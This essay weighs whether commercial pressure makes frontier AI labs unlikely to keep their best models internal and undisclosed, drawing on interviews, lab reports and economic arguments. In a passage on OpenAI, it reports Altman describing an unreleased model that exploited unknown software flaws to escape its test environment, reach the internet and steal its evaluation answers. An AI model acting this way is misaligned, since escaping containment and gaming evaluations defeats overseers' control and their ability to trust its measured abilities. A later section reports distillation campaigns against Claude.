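# Do revenue and user data make secret internal use of frontier AI unlikely?

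## The claim and what secret internal use means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies build them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) count five in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies, or labs, sell access to their models by subscription and through programming interfaces (APIs), which let other firms build the models into their own products. The labs also use the models internally to write code, run tests and, increasingly, help build the next models. This internal use often begins before customers can buy access to the model, and a lab may disclose little or nothing about it.

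Some people think commercial pressure limits secret internal use of frontier AI. Labs earn money and collect data by selling their models widely, so on this view they will not keep their strongest models to themselves for long, especially not in secret. Others expect labs to hold back their best models because those models have become so useful for AI research. The dispute is hard to judge as stated, because "keeping a model" can mean several things, some of which are compatible with strong sales.

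### From training to release

Training has two main parts. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge amount of it. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Along the way they save snapshots, which are working copies of the unfinished model. Employees can use these snapshots for their work, so internal use may start before training ends. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of its model Claude Opus 4.6 during late training, and that a growing number of staff used the model.

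Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows the later stages most clearly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes the sequence. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so the company held a 24-hour review, its first of the kind, to make sure the model would not damage internal infrastructure. Staff received the first early version on February 24. Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore decided against general release and offered the model to a number of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work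 only.

A developer can also use limited and public release at the same time. Anthropic offered a later model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What everyone else can learn |
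|---|---|---|
| Training | The developers at work on it | Usually nothing, unless the company announces the training run |
| Internal use | Employees, and in some cases evaluators whom the company lets in | Whatever the company publishes, the law requires or insiders leak |
| Outside testing | Chosen testers, including government bodies | Findings that the testers and the company agree to publish |
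| Limited release | Chosen partners, under restrictive terms | The company's announcement and the partners' accounts |
| Public release | Any customer who accepts the ordinary terms | How the released version behaves, though not how the company uses it inside |

These stages are conventions, and a company can change them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In a passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei says he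 would like legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Such a wait restricts the use of a model to build its successors, but the company could still use the model internally for other purposes.

### The claim, step by step

Set out in full, the reasoning from commerce to openness runs as follows.

1. Labs need revenue, to pay for computing power and to satisfy investors. They also need user data, meaning records of how customers use a model: their prompts, corrections, ratings and accepted suggestions.
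2. Only wide release supplies revenue and user data on the scale that labs need.
3. Labs therefore release their best models soon after building them.
4. Secret internal use of a much better model is therefore unlikely.

Some people in the field hold the financial half of this view. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 and asked, among other things, whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Financial pressure came up in ten of the interviews as a reason to expect release. A startup founder thought that people overrate the chances of secrecy, because "holding a model back is expensive" and labs must show investors growing revenue to raise another $20 billion every year. But of the 20 participants with a clear opinion, only a fifth expected public release. Half expected labs to keep these models internal, and the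 rest thought it would depend on the company or on government. The interviewers had invited 182 people and did not sample at random, so the participants' reasons are more informative than the counts.

Critics dispute different steps of the argument. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, disputes step 2. It argues that labs will probably begin to earn revenue from internal use, for instance by trading on financial markets or discovering drugs, in which case a lab could make money from a model without selling access to it. In the discussion of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, one participant disputes the role of user data, expecting labs to gain less from user growth than they once did and so to lose interest in releasing their best models. Both objections are conjectures about what labs will do. The move from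 step 3 to step 4 would be weak even if every premise about money and data were true, because prompt release and secret use can both happen.

### Four outcomes under one name

When someone predicts that labs will or will not "keep their best models", the prediction could concern any of four outcomes.

Pistillo points out that a lab can keep a model exclusively internal for the model's whole lifetime. The company Safe Superintelligence says its only product will be a safe superintelligence. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) infer from this that all its earlier systems will very likely stay inside the company.

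A lab might release a model after a long delay, by which time it has a better one. Or it might hold the model for a short time, weeks or a few months, while staff test it and prepare safeguards. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, which falls somewhere between the two, and there is no agreed cutoff for a short delay.

The remaining outcome, undisclosed internal use, concerns what outsiders know, whereas the other three concern when the public gets the model. It can therefore occur alongside any of them. A lab can use a model secretly for two months and then start selling it, or use it openly for years and never sell it.

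The commercial argument is strongest against the possibility that a lab never releases a model to customers, since the lab would give up all the sales that model would have brought. It has some force against a long delay and hardly any against a short one. It has no direct bearing on whether the lab discloses what it runs internally, because customers pay for the model they can use, whatever else the lab is running.

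The wish to sell also can't eliminate the delay before release, because a model's developers can use it before customers can. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) says the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually stay internal for months while they go through safety testing and refinement. Pressure for revenue may shorten that period. *Model access for third parties* lists this pressure among the forces that do, but its author guesses that slower government decisions and heavier vetting will outweigh it and that delays will grow.

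The faster AI progresses, the more a short release delay matters. *Model access for third parties* uses Uplift(T) for the help that the best internal model gives at time T, and Uplift(T − δ) for the help from the best internal model δ weeks earlier. If a lab releases each model δ weeks after it starts using it internally, the ratio Uplift(T)/Uplift(T − δ) is one measure of the internal-public gap, the difference in ability between the lab's best internal model and its best public one. As a hypothetical example, if uplift doubles every year, a six-week delay leaves the internal model about 8 percent ahead. If uplift doubles every three months, the same delay leaves it about 38 percent ahead. The gap could therefore widen even if the lab kept releasing its models as promptly as before.

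A lab can keep using a model internally after releasing it. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", which suggests that a model stops counting once it goes on sale. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) reject that definition in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. They count any model that a lab uses for sensitive tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can use it too. Their examples include OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Their definition suits this question better, because selling a model doesn't make it less useful for the lab's own research. Selling it may, however, leave less computing power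 for the lab's researchers and reduce its lead over rivals who buy access.

### Withheld and secret

A withheld model is one in internal use or limited release that the public cannot get, whether or not the public knows it exists. Secret internal use is narrower, because the lab does not disclose the model's existence, abilities or uses to the public or to regulators. A model can be withheld without being secret, though people often confuse the two. In 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but published a system card of more than 240 pages on it. In November, the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The same month, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* to report that both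 companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. One of the withheld models, a research version of Claude, was already famous because a mathematician at Anthropic had used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Secrecy about internal use comes in degrees, and a lab may be open about a model's abilities while hiding how it uses the model. Charnock and colleagues list what they think labs should disclose, and a lab could withhold these details even after announcing a model and publishing its test scores. The list includes the share of internal computing that goes to such models, how long they run without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

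What counts as secret also depends on who does not know. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed generally used "internal" to mean that a lab withholds a model from the public, not necessarily from government agencies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so officials there may learn things the public does not. However, Charnock and colleagues observe that the law does not specify what information about internal use a lab must give.

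The claim also depends on how long internal use must go undisclosed to count as secret. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, objects to labs "developing models in secret and only announcing them upon release". Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally six weeks before publishing its system card. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that partner organisations also had the model well before the announcement, which would mean that even a limited release went undisclosed for a while. If a few undisclosed weeks count, secret internal use is close to ordinary practice and step 4 of the claim is false. The version worth testing is that a lab is unlikely to go many months using a model much better than anything on sale without outsiders learning of it.

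### What a lab would give up

That version also has a problem, because a lab can sell one model while hiding a better one. A participant in the interviews by Field and colleagues described how a lab can do this. It trains a large model but does not release it, partly because serving it would be uneconomical and partly because rivals could copy some of its ability by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Instead, the lab distils the large model into cheaper ones and sells those, so it still gets revenue and user data. The claim therefore holds only if the best model would bring in substantially more of both than the next best. Three terms from economics help to specify how much more.

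Incremental revenue is the extra revenue a lab earns from selling its best model rather than only its next best. If a lab would earn $10 billion a year with its best model on sale and $9 billion without it, its incremental revenue is $1 billion a year, and it would lose only that amount by holding the model back.

A data network effect is a loop in which more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. For example, drivers who use a navigation app reveal traffic jams when they slow down. The app uses that data to find better routes, which leads more drivers to install it. Where this loop is strong, a lab that offers a second-best product risks losing users to a rival and then falling further behind.

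Diminishing returns weaken the loop, because each further unit of data improves the product less than the one before. For example, ten slow cars are enough to reveal a traffic jam, and an eleventh adds almost nothing. A lab with hundreds of millions of users on an older model may already have so much data that more would add little, unless people use a stronger model in ways that give the lab new information.

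Whether labs' need for revenue and data makes long secret use of a much better model unlikely therefore depends on several questions of fact:

- How long have labs used their models before releasing them, and is that period changing?
- How much does user data improve a language model, and can a lab get most of the benefit from customers of a weaker one?
- How much revenue would a lab lose by selling only its second-best model?
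- How much does its best model speed up a lab's own research, and is that worth more than what customers would pay for the same computing power?
- Could a lab hide such use for months, given reporting duties, talkative employees and the traces that a much better model leaves in the lab's public work?

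## The case that labs must release their best models widely

### Recovering the cost of training

A frontier model costs a great deal to train and does not stay at the frontier for long. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan, used these facts to argue for prompt release. He was criticising the US government, not predicting what labs would choose to do. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI had agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners.

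Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says that labs earn back "a significant fraction" of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. He writes that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window".

Ball gives no figures, but a hypothetical case shows how much timing could matter. Suppose a model earns $400 million a month, after running costs, for the six months before any rival matches it, and $100 million a month for the next six, for a total of $3 billion. If the lab delays release by two months and rivals still catch up on the same date, the lab loses $800 million. If it delays release by all six months, it loses $2.4 billion, or 80% of the total.

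The example assumes that rivals progress at the same speed whether or not the lab releases its model. They may progress more slowly without a release, because distillation requires access to the model's outputs. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that if a lab has only about six months to recoup its research spending before someone distils its model, it will want to restrict access. Ball draws the opposite conclusion from a similarly short window. In the extreme case, where rivals cannot catch up without access, a two-month delay does not shorten the lab's lead, and the lab collects the same $3 billion two months later.

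Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is less worried about distillation. Huxiu's *Sam Altman谈Kimi发布、蒸馏与AI安全* (2026), a Chinese write-up of a July podcast interview, reports that it is not among his ten biggest concerns. He expects OpenAI to have enough usage to pay for training huge models even at modest margins. His view weakens Leicht's reason for restricting access. It also weakens Ball's argument, because a company with that much revenue depends less on what any one model earns in its first few months.

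Competition seems to make labs release quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers only six weeks after GPT-5.4. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, takes this as a sign of how fiercely labs are competing for business customers. The psychologist Gary Marcus, quoted by Fortune (2026), sees price wars and low or negative margins because the companies are all "building more or less the same product". If he is right, a lab can charge well above cost only while its model is clearly better than the others, so the months in the lead are worth a lot. But frequent releases do not show how long staff used each model beforehand, since a lab could release a model every six weeks and always be two versions ahead internally.

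Like the commercial argument in general, the need to recover costs is most persuasive as a reason not to withhold a model permanently or delay its release for long, and it has no bearing on disclosure. It gives a lab more reason to avoid even a short delay, though the lab may decide the delay is worth the cost. OpenAI announced the limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, and Fortune (2026) reported that the public would get the models on July 9, about two weeks later.

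A lab that interrupts access may also lose its customers' trust. After the export controls, Fortune (2026) argued that potential customers now had to recognise that it might be unwise to rely on American frontier models for anything essential. This gives a lab a reason not to withdraw a model that people already depend on, but a much weaker reason to release one that nobody outside the lab has used.

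### Data centres for a world market

Ball's other economic point is that companies are building data centres expecting to sell AI services to almost the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved firms.

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend $600 billion on computing power, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The July presentation also projected that OpenAI would burn $278 billion in cash. A company that expects to spend so much more than it takes in has to persuade investors that revenue from customers will eventually cover its spending. In the interview that Huxiu wrote up, Altman described a loop in which stronger models attract more use, use brings in revenue, and revenue pays for the next round of training.

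That is a strong reason to sell AI on a huge scale, so it counts heavily against the possibility that a lab would never sell anything. It is a weaker reason to sell the best model, because the same chips can run an older one. A data centre built for customers can also run experiments for the lab's own researchers. If chips are scarce, high demand may lead a lab to ration its best model, as Leicht expects, because each extra user of a frontier model uses a lot of computing power.

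### The value of ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create far more value by doing ordinary jobs than by speeding up research and development (R&D). Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published their argument in 2025 as *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They were responding to a view they found in the writings and interviews of Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI will benefit the economy mainly by speeding up R&D.

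Erdil and Barnett start from past growth in the United States. Between 1988 and 2022, labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Part of that growth came from giving workers more and better equipment (capital deepening), and about 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth not explained by changes in the amounts of labour and capital. Research contributes to total factor productivity, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that privately funded research added 0.2 points a year. Erdil and Barnett use another study to credit public research with about the same amount.

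| Source of growth in US labour productivity | Points per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Private research | 0.2 | About a tenth |
| Public research | About 0.2 | About a tenth |
| Capital deepening | About 0.95 | About half |
| Everything else, such as better management and learning on the job | About 0.55 | Somewhat under a third |
| Total | About 1.9 | |

All research together explains about a fifth of the growth. Capital deepening contributes about five times as much to growth as private research does, in line with spending. The country invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research.

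Labour in general is a much larger target for automation than research. A 1 percent increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6 percent, a ratio that economists call an elasticity. Erdil and Barnett think the elasticity for research is probably about a fifth as large. Even when they assume that research causes all growth in total factor productivity, they get an elasticity of only 0.3. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour.

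Erdil and Barnett argue that selling AI for research, or doing the research itself, may earn a lab only a small part of the value it creates, because most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the firm that does it. They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They went through 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone, while the others involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. By the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, they argue, it will be able to do most other jobs too. They expect labs to make more money from AI that can browse the internet and operate office software than from AI that reasons like a Nobel laureate but can help researchers only with narrow tasks.

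Critics replied that AI research differs from research in general. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them could save money even if the AI doing their work is expensive to run. AI research can also succeed despite many failed ideas, as long as a few are excellent. It faces little regulation, and labs can train models for it using their own expertise and private records, such as the history of their code. Critics also argued that past growth is a poor guide because research has always depended on a small number of people who can each do only a few hours of hard thinking a day, a limit that AI could remove. Some also thought that automating research in AI, chips and weapons could matter more for national power than its contribution to growth suggests.

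Barnett answered that the claim was narrower than some critics had assumed. He thinks technological progress matters, but that it needs infrastructure, tools and supporting labour as well as researchers, so automating research alone would raise output much less than automating labour broadly. This is a good defence of the claim about the economy, but it does not answer the point about AI labs. A lab can automate its own research first even if other uses of AI are worth more to society. This is already happening to some extent. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, although people still set the priorities and judged the results. Writers at Epoch AI also doubt that automating AI research would speed up progress much, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas.

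For withheld models, however, it may not matter much whether office work or research is the more valuable use, because a lab can sell a model for one and use it for the other on the same day. Erdil and Barnett's figures suggest that a lab that never sold its models would give up most of what they could earn, which makes permanent withholding unattractive. But the figures are far too coarse to predict whether a lab will start selling a model two months after training or ten.

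A large market for AI in general also does not show that a lab must sell its best model at once, because cheaper models can do much ordinary work. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced three models: Sol, the strongest, at $30 per million output tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), Terra at $15 and Luna at $6. Terra performed about as well as the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price. If OpenAI had sold only Terra and Luna, it could still have served a large market. It would have lost the additional revenue from Sol, but we cannot infer that amount from the size of the general market.

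Erdil and Barnett expect AI to disrupt many jobs before it transforms science. If they are right, the public would have plenty of warning of what AI can do, and a lab would find it harder to take the world completely by surprise. But people who see AI doing office work learn only what the models on sale can do, and that the lab's internal model is probably at least as good.

### Feedback, investors and staff

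Selling widely also gives labs information. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) says that growing adoption gives the company "the revenue, real-world feedback, and visibility into demand" that it needs. Knowing how much customers will use helps a company decide how much computing power to buy. Feedback can also help improve the models, though how much it helps has to be measured.

Some of this information can come only from people using the new model. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI wanted to find out whether its safeguards would stop misuse without getting in the way of legitimate work. Customers of an older model with different safeguards could not have provided that feedback, but a small group of partners could, at least at first. The need for feedback is therefore a reason to let some outsiders use a new model rather than keep it exclusively internal for long, but it is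 a weaker reason to release the model to everyone immediately.

A visible product also helps a lab raise money. One startup founder in the interviews described earlier thought secrecy was unlikely because labs must show investors growing revenue. A release can also make it harder for competitors to raise money. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and wrote that such a release "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in a 2026 court case.

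The email also shows that the model a lab releases to discourage competitors need not be its best. GPT-3 was more than two years old when Altman made the proposal, and OpenAI already had GPT-4, a much stronger model, which it did not release until March 2023.

Hiring may work in a similar way. Talented people may prefer a company whose products their friends use, and employees who own shares benefit when sales raise the company's value. But a lab can also attract people by offering access to things outsiders can't see. Safe Superintelligence has recruited researchers without having a product to sell. In Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball said he decided to join partly because he felt he could not do his best work on AI policy without knowing what labs know. He is one person, and he works on policy, but his example shows that unreleased models can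 also help a lab recruit. Hiring gives a lab a reason not to stay invisible for years, but it hardly affects whether the lab releases a particular model this month or next.

In the same interview, Ball gives a political reason for wide release. He thinks a government is less likely to seize control of AI companies if every bank, university and industry has a stake in them. "I want all the capitalists on the side of AI", he says. This gives labs a reason to sell to many customers, but not necessarily to sell their best models, because a bank can come to depend on a lab's second-best model just as easily. Ball's move to OpenAI also gives him an interest in the question, since the company would benefit from fewer government limits on what it can sell.

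### What lab leaders say they want

Labs might also release their best models because their leaders want to. OpenAI's leaders said several times in 2026 that they favour wide access. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, compared AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s and changed ordinary life as access spread. In the July interview, according to Huxiu, Altman said he wanted to bring AI to everyone and objected to concentrating control of it in the name of safety. In another statement, quoted in Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*, he warned that a handful of companies could end up holding power through superintelligence, and said OpenAI aimed to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible".

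These statements make it somewhat less likely that OpenAI will permanently keep its best models from the public. Breaking a public promise would be embarrassing, and employees and customers could hold the company to it. However, the promise sets no deadline, and because it is also good for business, it is weak evidence of what Altman would do if withholding a model became more profitable than selling it.

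OpenAI has combined wide access with delay. When it announced GPT-5.6, it wrote "We believe in broad access" in the same paragraph that explained why only selected partners would get the models at first. It objected to making that kind of government process the long-term default, but it had also spent several weeks testing and strengthening the safeguards itself. In 2026 OpenAI also announced that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. OpenAI was selling AI to a mass market at the time, but its customers could not use that model.

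Altman prefers wide access but does not seem committed to releasing every model as soon as it works, so longer delays are possible. He told the July interviewer about an unreleased model that had exploited a series of previously unknown software flaws to escape its test environment, get onto the internet and steal the answers to its evaluation. Huxiu reports that OpenAI paused training to rethink its security, and that Altman thought the pace of development might have to change to give society time to strengthen its defences.

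The blogger Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, agreed with most of Ball's essay but thought some restrictions on the very best models were inevitable and necessary. Ball expects internal use to become more important. He told Cognitive Revolution that labs will increasingly make their most consequential decisions, including decisions about AI that improves itself, before any public release. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would come too late to affect those decisions.

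## The case that labs will keep their best models for themselves

### Selling research tools to rivals

When a lab sells a model to the public, its competitors can buy it too. If the model can do part of an AI researcher's job, those competitors can use it to build better models of their own. AI Frontiers made this point in August 2025 and predicted that labs would have more reason to keep such models internal as AI approached human level at technical work. Google had already trained a coding assistant, Gemini for Google, on its private data and offered it only to its own engineers.

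The more a model speeds up research, the stronger a lab's incentive to keep it to itself. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its rivals and its newest model makes research 20 percent faster. If the lab keeps the model to itself for a year, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 14.4 months at the old pace, while its rivals make 12 months' worth, and its lead grows to 8.4 months. If it sells the model, everyone speeds up equally and the lead stays at six months. A model that doubled the speed of research would widen the lead to 18 months if the lab kept it private for a year.

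The rivals in this example have no useful models of their own, which is unrealistic. If their models already made their research 15 percent faster, keeping the better model for a year would add only about two and a half weeks to the lab's lead. A lab therefore gains much from exclusive use only if its model is well ahead of its rivals' models.

In the interviews by Field and colleagues, competitive advantage was the most common reason given for either withholding or releasing models, cited as a reason for withholding in 12 of the 25 interviews. Limited computing power came up as a reason for withholding in ten, the same number that cited financial pressure as a reason for release. A former frontier-lab researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do work that would cost $1 million in AI researchers' salaries, in which case a lab would lose out by renting the same chips to customers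 for less than that. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to reserve advanced coding and research systems increasingly for themselves. This prediction is looser than the one about public release, where only half of those with a clear opinion expected labs to keep the models internal.

Scarce computing power is a better reason to charge a high price for the best model than to withhold it. If an hour of the model is worth ten times as much to the lab's researchers as to a typical customer, the lab can charge ten times as much and serve the few who will still pay. A high price would exclude customers such as insurers and law firms, but the remaining buyers may well be rival labs, which value research as highly as the seller does and are the buyers it worries about most.

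The lab could instead sell the model with safeguards that block its use for AI research. *Model access for third parties* mentions such safeguards, but its author could not recall any programme that lifts them for approved outsiders the way OpenAI and Anthropic lift their cybersecurity safeguards.

Stix and colleagues take the research argument furthest. They imagine a company going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and suggest that revenue from selling access could then look small beside what the company would gain by using the model itself. They also expect the winner to take the whole market, citing the International AI Safety Report's estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run. Those costs give the leader a reason to sell to everyone, since each extra customer is cheap to serve. Keeping the model private makes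 sense only if doing so helps the lab reach a later system, such as AI that matches humans at most mental work, that is worth more than the sales it gives up along the way. Stix and colleagues think it may be, but they acknowledge that little is publicly known about what labs do internally.

### When several labs are nearly tied

Big Technology's July 2026 newsletter article *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that labs will hoard their best models, for reasons that don't depend on AI research. It begins by arguing that the idea of one or two labs building superhuman AI and selling it at a vast markup has collapsed, because Chinese companies offer strong models free to download, and Google, Meta and SpaceX can build models without needing to profit from them. There may soon be five to seven leading labs.

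A lab with a long lead should sell its model at a high price, while one tied with several others should sell products built on its model, because competition will push down the price of the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have a narrow lead, and Big Technology thinks their best option may be to stop selling their best models and use them to build products that nobody else can.

A small difference between models can make a large difference between products. Customers will pay only slightly more for a slightly better model, but a program that can finish a company's accounts without help is worth far more than one that gets stuck on the final step. If the lab sells its model, every software company can use it to build the better accounting program, and competition among them passes most of the benefit on to users. If the lab keeps the model, it can sell the only such program until rivals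 catch up, and by then many of its customers may not want to switch.

Whether a lab profits from keeping its best model for its own products depends on what it gives up. Suppose it would earn $300 million a year in profit from selling its best model to makers of accounting software, but only $100 million from selling them an older one. Hoarding then pays in that market if it adds more than $200 million a year to the profits of the lab's own accounting program. Hoarding looks less profitable across the whole business, because the lab would lose sales of its best model to hospitals, banks, game studios and everyone else who wants direct access, and it can build only a limited number of products itself. One frontier-lab researcher told Field and colleagues that labs have "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world because they know so much less about every field other than AI.

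Big Technology concedes that labs would "likely demolish" their API revenue by hoarding their best models, just as they prepare to go public. The article also notes that Altman rejected the idea that same week, but suggests that financial pressure might lead labs to hoard, however unlikely that seems now.

A lab that wants to compete with its customers may also do better to sell to them first. An analysis on Lawfare describes how a lab could study what businesses do with its models and use what it learns to build competing products, though it is unclear whether any lab does this. A lab can also favour its own products without withholding a model, by giving competing apps slower or more expensive access. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes banning that kind of discrimination.

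The argument also depends on nearly tied labs being unable to charge much for their models, but so far they can. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) covers R1, a Chinese model, and Kimi K3, a later one that reached the frontier with weights anyone can download. Users have kept paying several times as much for closed models as for open ones, partly because switching is costly, and use of both kinds grew after R1 came out. But the paper warns that companies that depend too heavily on selling access to models may see their margins shrink.

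Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, an essay in an AI newsletter, supports both sides. Its author would pay $2,000 a month for today's coding agents and thinks people who rely on them will always pay extra for the best. But the author expects labs to offer their best models through APIs later than in their own products, to save computing power, avoid distillation and concentrate on the most profitable uses. These effects should be clear within five to ten years, so they may not yet be visible in labs' behavior.

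Even if Big Technology is right, the result would be far from secret internal use. A lab that puts its best model inside a coding tool or an office assistant still shows millions of people what the model can do, and collects revenue and user data from them. Only the software companies that wanted direct access to the model would not get it. The product argument also conflicts with the research argument, because a lab with a long lead can charge the most for its model but also gains the most from keeping it for its own research.

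### Making money without customers

A lab might also use its best model to earn money directly. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* gives financial trading as its main example. Many employees of AI companies used to work at trading firms, and language models already help with some trading strategies, such as reading earnings reports and news wires for signs of where prices will go.

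Traders make money from an edge, which is knowledge or an ability that others lack. When more firms get the same edge, they all trade on the same price differences until little of those differences is left. The post's author assumes that the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. If one firm would earn $12 billion from an edge, two firms would earn $6 billion between them, or $3 billion each. Four firms would earn $3 billion between them, or $750 million each. On this assumption, a lab that sells its model to trading firms shrinks the total profit and has to share what remains with its customers.

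But the same formula applies to labs. If four labs have equally good models and all of them trade, each earns a sixteenth of what one would earn alone. The author argues that labs will struggle to make enough money by selling models because open-source competitors can catch up with the frontier in 6 to 12 months. If competitors can catch up that quickly, a trading edge will not last long either. A lab would have to find a new edge with each model, while its rivals tried to do the same.

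Trading revenue is also small compared with what labs plan to spend. The author estimates that the whole trading industry takes in about $200 billion a year. A lab that captured a tenth of that would need more than 40 years to cover the $856 billion that OpenAI aims to spend on computing power. Trading could pay for a smaller lab or add to a large one's income, but it could hardly replace sales to customers.

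Profits from drug discovery, the other main example, can last longer than those from a trading edge, because a patent can protect a drug for years after rivals' models have caught up. However, a new drug has to go through years of trials before it earns anything, and the company needs laboratories and medical expertise as well as a good model. A lab also has less reason to keep its model to itself than it does in trading, because two companies that use the same model to look for treatments for different diseases do little to reduce each other's profits.

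One reader of the post asked why shopping centres lease units to shops instead of running the shops themselves. The author replied that most shops earn little and other people are better at running them, whereas trading can be extremely profitable for whoever has exclusive use of the best model. That is a fair answer for trading, but in most of the economy labs would still earn more by selling access to their models than by running the businesses themselves. The author expects labs to keep selling models, but only their second-best ones.

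There is little evidence yet that labs are keeping their best models for themselves. According to the post, Safe Superintelligence is rumoured to trade internally, other labs work with trading firms, and Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a company that could help it discover drugs. But a lab that works with trading firms is sharing at least some of its AI with them, and Anthropic can own a drug business and still sell Claude to other drug companies.

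### What rivals can copy

There is much better evidence that releasing a model helps a lab's rivals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and of training their own models on the results. One of the labs, MiniMax, accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Also in February, OpenAI complained to a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs in this way, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

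Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put the Alibaba count at over 151 million by September. It names seven Chinese labs and gives figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
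|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The averages assume that each campaign ran steadily. They also measure effort, and are a poor guide to how much ability the companies copied. Moonshot, for instance, secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers to them as its own model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Alibaba instructed Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer, because a model learns more from training on the steps than on the result alone.

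Alibaba also used Claude to help build its model-training systems and to research new model designs. AI Frontiers warned that a competitor could use a lab's model this way to speed up its own research. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so refusing to sell to a rival was not enough to prevent this.

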